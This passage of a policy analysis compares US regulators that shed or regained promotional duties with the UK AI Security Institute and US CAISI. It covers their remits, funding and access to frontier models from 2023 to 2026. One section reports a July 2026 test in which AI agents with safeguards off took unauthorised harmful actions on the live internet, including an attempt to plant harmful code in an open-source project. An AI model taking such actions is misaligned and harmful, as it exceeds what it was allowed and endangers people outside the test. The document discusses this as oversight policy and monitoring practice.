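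The U.S. Congress' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* split the AEC into a research agency and the NRC, with the stated aim of more efficient management. After the oil embargo of 1973, politicians wanted an agency devoted to energy research, so the split also had support from people who wanted more nuclear power. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC got its own research office, so it no longer had to rely on promoters of nuclear power to study the dangers of nuclear power.

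The NRC also inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, along with their rules and habits. Hendrie was chairman in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. The NRC became much stricter only after the accident. It paused licensing, ordered expensive changes at existing plants and expanded its programme of inspectors based at the plants.

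The AEC had also begun to change before it lost its promotional duty. In 1971 its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry to expect a referee, not an ally. Any effect of the split itself would have to appear between 1975 and 1979, when orders for new reactors were collapsing for economic reasons, and the investigators of Three Mile Island were unimpressed by the NRC's work in those years. The strongest argument for the split is that an AEC still promoting nuclear power might have found it harder to halt licensing after the accident.

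The NRC had survived an effort to dismantle it by the early 1980s, when Wellock and Boyle end their history. This is some evidence that a body concerned only with safety can last. But no company could run a reactor without the NRC's licence, and AI testing bodies have no comparable power.

### What Congress deleted from the aviation law

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also began with two duties. In May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Lunken reports in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* that critics asked whether the FAA had let cost-cutting affect safety. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña called for a single mission, "safety and only safety". A senator who had worked on the resulting bill said it would settle the question "once and for all".

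The law Congress passed that October was more modest. Its section titled "Elimination of dual mandate" made safety and security the highest priorities. But it deleted only "promoting" from the old law's phrase "promoting, encouraging" civil aeronautics, and kept "encouraging". Another section was now headed "Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". In their report on the final text, the congressional negotiators wrote that they wanted to address "any public perceptions" of a conflict and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

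The 1996 reform of the FAA is a poor test of whether removing an agency's promotional duty improves oversight, because it removed so little of that duty. The FAA's later failures are therefore weak evidence that such reforms don't work.

The same Act made other changes that may have mattered more. It gave the FAA more independence from the Transportation Department on rules, staff and purchasing. It also barred the FAA from disclosing safety information that companies had volunteered, if disclosure would discourage them from volunteering more. AI testing bodies now make the same trade informally, disclosing less to the public to keep their access to companies.

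### The 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights, and pilots were largely unaware of MCAS.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed "regulatory capture" for the FAA's part in the disaster. Much of its evidence concerns delegation. For decades the FAA has let qualified employees of manufacturers check designs on its behalf, and it relied on them more as aircraft became more complex. Under a system the FAA set up in 2005, Boeing itself appointed and managed about 1,500 such employees. The FAA office overseeing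 them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 62 of these employees.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%, including work on MCAS that the FAA had originally kept.

The representatives were supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. Several knew that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. The representatives didn't tell the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported potential undue pressure.

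FAA managers also overruled their own specialists. At least six refused to endorse a plan that let Boeing leave the 737 MAX's rudder cable exposed to fragments from a failed engine, and managers allowed the design anyway. For the earlier 787, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the lithium batteries in a steel container. Managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who concluded that the batteries didn't need one. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container.

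The rudder cable and MCAS cases were different kinds of failure. FAA managers knew about the danger from the rudder cable and sided with the manufacturer, which fits the charge of capture fairly well. With MCAS, most of the FAA officials who needed to know that the software had changed did not. Boeing made it more powerful in 2016 without telling the office that supervised its certification work. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew but did not pass the news on, so even an official with no wish to help Boeing could have approved the aircraft on the same incomplete information.

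Industry did influence the FAA's system of delegation. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with companies on improving certification. A Boeing employee and an FAA manager co-chaired the resulting committee, and the FAA expanded delegation partly on its advice. This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, since industry acted and policy shifted in its favor, although industry acted openly and at the invitation of Congress.

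Delegation also coincided with an extraordinary safety record, with only one passenger death on American airlines between 2010 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought this record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. An FAA staff survey completed in 2020 supports the committee's concern about deference. In the aircraft certification service, 56% of respondents thought that outside pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the staff invited replied, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to reply.

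The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. Congress tightened the rules on certification in 2020. In January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA put more inspectors in the factories. In March it finished a special audit, which found that Boeing was breaking manufacturing rules, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*.

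That October the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) still judged the FAA's processes "not effective" and made 16 recommendations. AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reported that the FAA did not use data to choose what to audit. KGW reported that the FAA had completed more audits than its rules required, but only during the first shift from Monday to Friday, so nobody checked work done at night or at weekends. Like the examination hours at Washington Mutual, the number of audits was a poor measure of whether oversight was working.

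### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, inspected their rigs and collected the government's share of the proceeds. It brought in about $13 billion a year from oil, gas and mining, so its managers had a financial reason to keep drilling on schedule, apart from any wish to help the industry. About 55 inspectors covered some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. In May 2010 Interior's inspector general reported that staff in one Louisiana office had accepted gifts from companies, and that an inspector had negotiated for a job with a company while inspecting its platforms.

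By then the Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded, killing 11 workers and starting the largest offshore oil spill in American history. Interior divided the agency into three: an office to collect revenue, a bureau to lease the seabed and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. This separation was much more thorough than the FAA's. The government also suspended deepwater drilling for several months, issued new rules on well design and hired more inspectors. It got permission to pay engineers more because oil companies kept outbidding it for staff.

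The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2016 that the restructuring had not fixed the safety bureau's long-standing weaknesses in investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement. The bureau was still using policies that predated the disaster. In 2021 the auditors found that the bureau didn't require regular underwater inspections of active pipelines, and that since the 1960s federal regulators had let companies leave about 97% of their disused pipeline on the floor of the Gulf.

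The bureau's rules also changed with the president. It adopted stricter well-control requirements in 2016 and relaxed some of them in 2019, under an administration that wanted more drilling. The bureau had no promotional mandate in either year, so pro-innovation framing, or its equivalent for oil, can evidently influence an agency even after it loses its formal duty to promote an industry.

Separation also did not give officials the industry's knowledge. The presidential commission on the spill found that the old agency's staff lacked the training and experience to judge deepwater drilling, and reorganising the agency could not supply them. The FAA's engineers had a similar problem with Boeing's software. The NRC was better placed because it had its own research office, but it still inherited officials who thought as the AEC had. Removing a promotional duty takes one pressure off an overseer,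 and the Hendrie memo suggests that this pressure can be real, but the overseer may still need the industry to explain the technology. The same would be true of any new AI regulator separate from UK AISI, unless it could hire enough experts and compel developers to share what they know.

### Promotion returns to the nuclear regulator

The NRC has recently moved in the opposite direction. The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed with support from both parties in 2024, required it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" civilian nuclear energy. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, included "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. The new mission resembles the FSA's duty to consider competitiveness more than the AEC's duty to build up an industry.

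President Trump went further in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. He criticised the NRC for excessive caution, set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, and told the NRC to reconsider its radiation standards and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In June 2025 he dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason. The NRC gave the order priority even when a lapse in government funding halted its normal operations. A notice on its website said that essential safety work and "essential progress" on activities specified in the order would continue.

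Supporters of these reforms make a serious argument that a regulator whose only goal is safety may be too cautious. People blame it for accidents but rarely for reactors that nobody built, even if coal plants ran for longer as a result and their pollution killed people. The NRC authorised no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012, although for most of that time hardly any company applied to build one.

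The clearest early effect of the order is faster reviews. In December 2025, NRC staff finished their safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the 27 originally planned. The review began before the order, and the NRC had already faced years of pressure to work faster, so the order can explain only part of the speedup. The faster review was not necessarily more lenient.

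The effect on safety will take much longer to appear, because reactors take years to build and serious accidents are rare. In the meantime, the NRC's refusals may be more informative. In January 2022 it rejected an application from the start-up Oklo because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. An 18-month deadline makes such a refusal easier if staff have to decide using the information they have, but harder if their superiors treat every refusal as a failure to deploy nuclear power.

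## The UK AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

UK AISI cannot refuse a developer a licence, as the American nuclear regulator did with Oklo, so it relies on its staff's knowledge and ability to persuade. On 14 February 2025 ministers redefined its purpose in terms of security and growth without changing its powers. It has since published findings that embarrassed a major developer. But it lost early access to important models for part of 2026, and Parliament has still not passed the law that ministers promised.

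### What the renaming changed

Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister in November 2023, wanted it to explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. By early 2025, its work also covered AI's wider effects on society, the danger of AI becoming autonomous, and how well developers' safeguards worked.

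Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, narrowed this remit at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would now concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle gave it a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and closer ties to the defence ministry's science laboratory. In its press release, the UK government linked these changes to growth, saying the revitalised institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". The government was arguing that AI spreads faster when it is tested, but the institute had just stopped examining bias, which is one of the public's worries about AI.

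Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, was "deeply concerned" that Kyle had cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn public opinion against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the change downgraded ethical considerations.

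Birtwistle's warning is a growth argument. Some firms had told DSIT's interviewers that they worried about bias in hiring, so a body meant to reassure them had good reason to keep studying it. The loss of that remit therefore fits the security framing better than the growth framing. Diplomacy may also have played a part, since Britain had joined the United States that week in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris.

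Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", while Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described a significant shift in its mission. Both overstated their case. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start, and neither he nor the critics said how much work on bias it had done. In a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was handling bias through an innovation challenge and its work on AI assurance, neither of which is a programme for testing frontier models. But according to the letter, the institute's concerns still included the possibility that models might become dangerous without any human misusing them. Some research on social effects also continued, and in October 2026 the institute's home page still featured a large study of how chatbots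 persuade people.

In his letter, Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The government had therefore framed the institute's work around growth without giving it a mandate to promote AI.

### Money and staff

In 2023, well before the renaming, ministers planned a budget of about £65 million a year for the institute. The February 2025 announcement added a team but mentioned no new money. By October 2026 the institute had more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan, and Stan reports that Bloomberg was describing it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The years before and after 2025 can't be compared exactly from these figures, because the budget figure is a plan and the staff count leaves out non-technical staff. But the figures suggest that the institute was in no financial danger.

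The growth language of 2025 cannot explain funding that ministers had promised in 2023, although Viscount Camrose was already linking safety to adoption then. The 2025 language may have helped to keep that funding under a government of a different party. Security language is a more plausible explanation for the newest funding. In September 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government had committed £115 million to a biosecurity programme and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, both as part of its defence investment plan. Narayan did not say that the institute would run either.

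The institute also gained influence at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. In November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, gave the prime minister a blunt warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and he read part of it to a parliamentary committee.

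The institute's legal position is weaker than its finances. It is a unit within a government department, so a minister could change its name and remit by announcement, and a future minister could presumably close it without Parliament's approval.

### Partnerships with the companies it tests

The government's new Sovereign AI unit arranged the agreement with Anthropic that Kyle announced alongside the renaming, which covered scientific research as well as public services. In the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered the company's Claude assistant to government agencies and promised to keep working with the institute.

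Ministers said they wanted more such agreements. OpenAI's memorandum, signed in July 2025, covered public services and AI infrastructure as well as sharing technical information with the institute. Google DeepMind agreed to a similar mix that December, and has a separate memorandum with the institute on research.

Combining the two subjects could strengthen or weaken oversight. A company that hopes to sell to the government has a reason to stay on good terms with its testers, but the government also has a reason not to upset a company whose products it wants to use. Proving that the government's reluctance had softened a finding would take the kind of evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for, such as an email from an official responsible for the partnership to the people writing up the tests.

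There is better evidence on whether the agreements secured access, and it is discouraging. Anthropic, the first to sign, released a model in September 2026 without showing it to the institute.

People, as well as documents, move between government and AI companies. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), committee chair Onwurah questioned Matt Clifford's appointment to a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". Her complaint concerned ARIA, not the testers, but an investigator applying Kwak's theory of cultural capture would examine social ties of this sort.

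### Which models the institute saw

The MPs who were concerned in May 2024 that the institute lacked access to some promised models asked the government to list the models the institute had tested, summarise the findings, and say which changes developers had made or refused. They also wanted it to name any developer that had denied access, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. A full answer, updated each year, would have let outsiders judge whether the institute was getting access to models, reporting its findings openly, and prompting developers to make changes.

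The institute's access to models improved before it was renamed. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published results from joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Pre-deployment testing of the main American models had become normal by 2026 and remained so until September.

| Model | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), OpenAI o1 | Late 2024 | Institute tested both before release |
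| Claude Mythos Preview | April and May 2026 | Institute tested two versions |
| Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Institute tested both with safeguards off |
| OpenAI Astra | Early September 2026 | Institute tested it in the week of its release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Early September 2026 | Anthropic did not submit it |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | White House reportedly asked the companies to withhold them |

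Mythos 5.1 was the first model that Anthropic had released without involving the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The omission was important because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards and was available for general use. The institute could still have examined Fable 5.1 after its release, but it would have learned much less about what the model could do with fewer restrictions, and any warning would have come too late to change the launch. Anthropic did use an outside tester, the research organisation METR.

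Anthropic left the institute out of testing for Mythos 5.1 four weeks after the institute reported, on 4 August, that an earlier Mythos model had misbehaved in its tests. The timing raises the possibility that the report led to the exclusion, which testers who depend on voluntary access have reason to fear. But the same report named an OpenAI model, and the institute was able to test OpenAI's Astra at about the time it missed Mythos 5.1.

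American policy is a better explanation. Jones reports that the Trump administration had banned exports of the previous Mythos generation over the summer, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government on expanding access beyond American organisations. A White House official later said its policy had always been to review new frontier models first. The testing of Astra doesn't quite fit that account either, so the policy may have been less consistent than the official claimed.

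Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the episode caused fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier AI. The Straits Times reported that the American reversal in October again allowed developers to share models with Britain before release. The reversal did not require them to do so.

### What it published about named models

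Much of the institute's published work on named models concerns their capabilities. The AI Security Institute called Claude Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A month later it tested a newer version on two cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack. The newer version completed the first range in six of ten attempts. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it also completed the second, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts, and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

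It is hard to say whether such a result is good or bad for the developer. Governments and companies learn from it that attacks are getting easier. It also supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos was too powerful for general release, which is alarming but does not discredit the company. Publishing a finding that a named model's safeguards fail, or that the model deceives its users, is a better test of the institute's candour because the developer gains nothing from it.

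The institute has also published results on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models it could test without the developers' permission because anyone can download their weights. It found that they matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. If dependence on developers were making the institute timid, its reports on these two models should be harsher than its reports on Anthropic and OpenAI. These findings show little sign of that, though they measure how far open models trail closed ones, which isn't really criticism of either.

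### The test that went wrong in July 2026

The strongest evidence of the AI Security Institute's candour came from an accident in late July 2026, when it was testing AI agents on cybersecurity challenges with the agents' safeguards off and with access to the internet. In ten of the 122 attempts, agents took a total of 19 harmful or potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. The activity had started on 25 July, so it may have continued for three days before anyone noticed.

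The agents ran on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The worst of the 19 actions was an attempt to slip harmful code into an open-source project. The institute stated in its technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

It published this on 4 August, a week after finding the problem, whereas the US Atomic Energy Commission had kept quiet about San Onofre for a month.

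Outside experts approved of the disclosure more than of the test. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in that summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, defended the experiment as good science and thought the institute was right to disclose what had happened, but he also saw a need for purpose-built monitoring. Narayan, a government minister, told Parliament that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all of the summer's incidents, including the institute's own and those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute has since tightened its limits on internet access and begun to monitor its evaluations in real time.

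Anthropic did not dispute the finding. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company acknowledged that Mythos 5 had taken "a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet" and promised an in-depth analysis. It also pointed out that the model had been running without its cyber safeguards and that the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

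In its report, the institute mainly admitted a lapse of its own, so the report is weaker evidence of how it treats developers than an ordinary bad test result would be. But the report also contained an adverse finding about a named product of a company that had signed a partnership with the government. The institute was evidently able to publish such a finding even though ministers had justified it by its contribution to growth.

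However, this finding was easier to publish than it might have been. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and responded cooperatively to the institute. The institute would also have struggled to stay silent, because the people and organisations its agents had targeted might have gone public first. The incident doesn't show how the institute handles a bad result that only it and the developer know about and that the developer would prefer to keep private.

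### The law that ministers promised

In January 2025, a month before the renaming, the government agreed with MPs that Britain needed legislation specific to AI. It said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and would establish the institute in law, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The change in legal status was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role with AI developers", so it would have made the institute harder to abolish without necessarily giving it a right to see their models.

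Nearly two years later, the government has delivered neither the rules nor the statutory footing. At the end of November 2026, the web page carrying the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell still described the institute as a research organisation within a department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted the same month that the institute would need legislation to compel companies to share models, and a parliamentary committee was still asking for statutory powers.

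Narayan's comments on legislation have varied with the audience. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the minister declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" at the Labour Party's autumn conference. Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer specialising in AI, thought this overstated English law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on unlicensed material, but the developer can still train on material it owns or has licensed. Even a ban on building superintelligence in Britain would not help the institute see models built in California. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

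Without a law, action on the institute's findings is voluntary, but some of it has been substantial. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, including the institute's. Anthropic's own incidents also contributed to the change, and the company still released the model.

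The institute has also influenced ministers. In its November letter, it warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Its directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham cited the letter when setting out principles for an international agreement in 2027. Few bodies set up to promote an industry would have written such a letter. But the passages that Burnham and the press quoted described a general danger and named no company, so the letter imposed no requirements on any developer.

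### Growth, security or expertise

Expertise seems to explain most of the institute's access. Anthropic and OpenAI were letting it test unreleased models in late 2024, before Kyle renamed it and gave it a new justification. Several other national institutes use its open-source testing software, Inspect, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Developers have a practical reason to admit people this skilled, however ministers describe the institute. But expertise doesn't explain the September interruption, since the institute had the same experts during the 17 days when Washington wanted them kept out.

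Security language explains the narrower remit, the Home Office team and probably some of the new money. It may also have a drawback that neither side of the growth debate has discussed much. The White House said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw new models. Governments that treat frontier models as a matter of national security will want to see them first, and a country whose testers depend on another country's companies is in a weak position to object. Britain's own security justification gives it little basis for calling such requests illegitimate, although its choice of name didn't cause the American request.

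The growth framing had fewer visible effects. It didn't keep Anthropic's model available in September, and it didn't stop the institute from publishing its findings about Mythos 5 in August. Ministers had not dropped the growth language by then, since Narayan still opened a statement on AI incidents a month later with the promise of economic growth.

If growth language did harm, it most likely did so by delaying legislation, since a government that wants AI companies to invest has an obvious reason to put off binding rules. But SCL reports that ministers also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing in their response to the AI action plan, their programme for getting economic benefits from AI, so they evidently thought then that the law was compatible with growth. The delay could equally reflect American pressure, or a belief that a bill wasn't needed, which is closer to what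 Narayan said.

The institute could still acquire a more promotional mandate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, want it to help British assurance firms become trusted suppliers and to help set the standards those firms would have to meet to win sensitive government work. They accept that ministers would have to widen its mandate deliberately. Helping assurance firms looks safer than helping developers because assurance firms profit when customers demand more testing, but DSIT found that AI developers were the largest group of British assurance suppliers. The institute could therefore end up promoting some of the companies whose models it tests.

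## How the US testing centre survived and gained access

In February 2025 the US centre was in much more danger than its British counterpart. A Democratic president had created it, many Republicans distrusted the word "safety" in its name, and journalists expected staff cuts to wreck it. The Commerce Secretary then removed "safety" from the name and added "innovation". By May 2026 the centre had agreements to test models from five leading American developers, and the Trump administration had asked Congress to nearly triple its appropriation.

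Supporters of growth language can reasonably argue that the new justification saved the centre. An administration that wanted American companies to win had little use for a body that seemed likely to slow them down, but it could use one that found flaws in their products, compared them with Chinese products and gave companies a single office to deal with. Developers could work with such a body without seeming to invite regulation. On this account, the growth language protected the centre's staff and skills until the spring of 2026, when the government suddenly needed them. The evidence that this language helped the centre survive is stronger than the evidence that it helped the centre gain access.

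### The first agreements

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after the president's 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a branch of the Commerce Department that has worked on measurement and technical standards since 1901. In August 2024 it reached its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies planned to research how to measure and reduce the dangers, and the institute planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements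 were not legally binding.

Two of the most important developers therefore granted the institute access while it still had "safety" in its name. But officials were already presenting its work as good for innovation. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, said that safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation", and NIST described the institute's guidelines as a way to accelerate safe innovation. As in Britain, the pro-innovation framing predated the renaming, which only made it more prominent.

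### A new name under a hostile administration

President Trump soon rescinded Biden's executive order, but this did not abolish the institute. In February 2025 the administration left the institute out of the AI summit in Paris. That month Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees, mostly recent hires with weak job protection, expected to be fired. The institute was especially exposed because it was barely a year old. Fortune (2025) put the possible losses at 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees and described the institute as "effectively done for".

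The institute was still operating in the summer, despite the threat these articles described. Some key people left NIST that spring. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), the centre kept some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety and a former OpenAI researcher.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone.

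Lutnick kept much of the institute's work, including developing voluntary standards, making agreements with developers and evaluating their models. He told the renamed centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological dangers and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The centre would also be the industry's main government contact for testing.

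Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie wrote that the core mission continued under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The list of testing duties supports MacKenzie's view, while Lutnick's reasons support Carvao's.

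The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave the centre a larger role. It recommended that the centre evaluate frontier models for national security risks, examine Chinese models, help other agencies test AI and develop standards for secure data centres. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) praised the plan's section on evaluating frontier models. The think tank IFP described the purpose of one group of the centre's tasks as helping American companies succeed and making American standards the global default. This is closer to a promotional mandate than anything British ministers gave UK AISI. However, IFP also notes that the plan's recommendations are worded as what agencies "should" do and are not binding.

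The centre might have closed without this change of language, because its opponents distrusted the word "safety". In November 2024, the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that many Republicans saw the AI safety movement as a progressive cause or an excuse for censorship, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. A new name let the administration keep the centre's testers while rejecting the movement.

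But Ball also said that NIST had many fans in both parties, and that he expected Republicans to find it easier than Democrats to focus on major AI risks. Officials may not have needed to drop the word "safety" either. In late May 2025 they were planning to call the body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and an early draft press release left its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). "Leadership" also appeals to national advantage, so the draft doesn't show that the centre could have survived without such language. It does suggest that officials had decided to keep the centre before they settled on "innovation".

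### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let it evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do research with the developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Officials from other agencies may take part through a group the centre runs.

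The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, meaning computer systems and premises approved for secret information. Testers there can use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking methods to judge whether a model's answers would help an attacker. These tests may teach the government more than open ones, but officials can publish less of the results.

The centre had renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. NIST did not explain how the terms changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic gained concessions or accepted closer scrutiny.

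NIST also announced that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. This is substantial work for a small office, but the figure is hard to use as a measure of access because it combines evaluations before and after release and may include several of the same model. NIST did not say how many major models the centre had missed. The rise from two partner companies to five is clearer evidence that access had improved.

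Less than a week later, the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Rozen reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions about the removal.

### Why the developers cooperated

The new agreements came eleven months after the renaming, and several other events were much closer in time.

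| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| June 2025 | Lutnick renames the institute |
| July 2025 | The administration pledges to test models with developers |
| April 2026 | Anthropic unveils Claude Mythos |
| Week before 5 May 2026 | The Pentagon announces agreements with seven AI companies |
| 4 May 2026 | The press reports that the White House may order government testing before release |
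| 5 May 2026 | The centre announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs an order creating a voluntary testing framework |
| June 2026 | Lutnick imposes export controls on Anthropic |

The timing strongly supports **alarm at the models' hacking ability** as an explanation. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) linked the agreements to officials' growing alarm about Mythos. IFP reports that the White House hastily formed a task force after the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Officials therefore had an urgent reason to ask for access, and a company that refused would have looked reckless.

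Alarm probably doesn't fully explain the agreements. The administration had promised such partnerships in July 2025, and four weeks is very little time to negotiate three agreements from scratch. Mythos may have sped up talks that had already begun. If so, the Action Plan, with its language of American dominance, helped start them.

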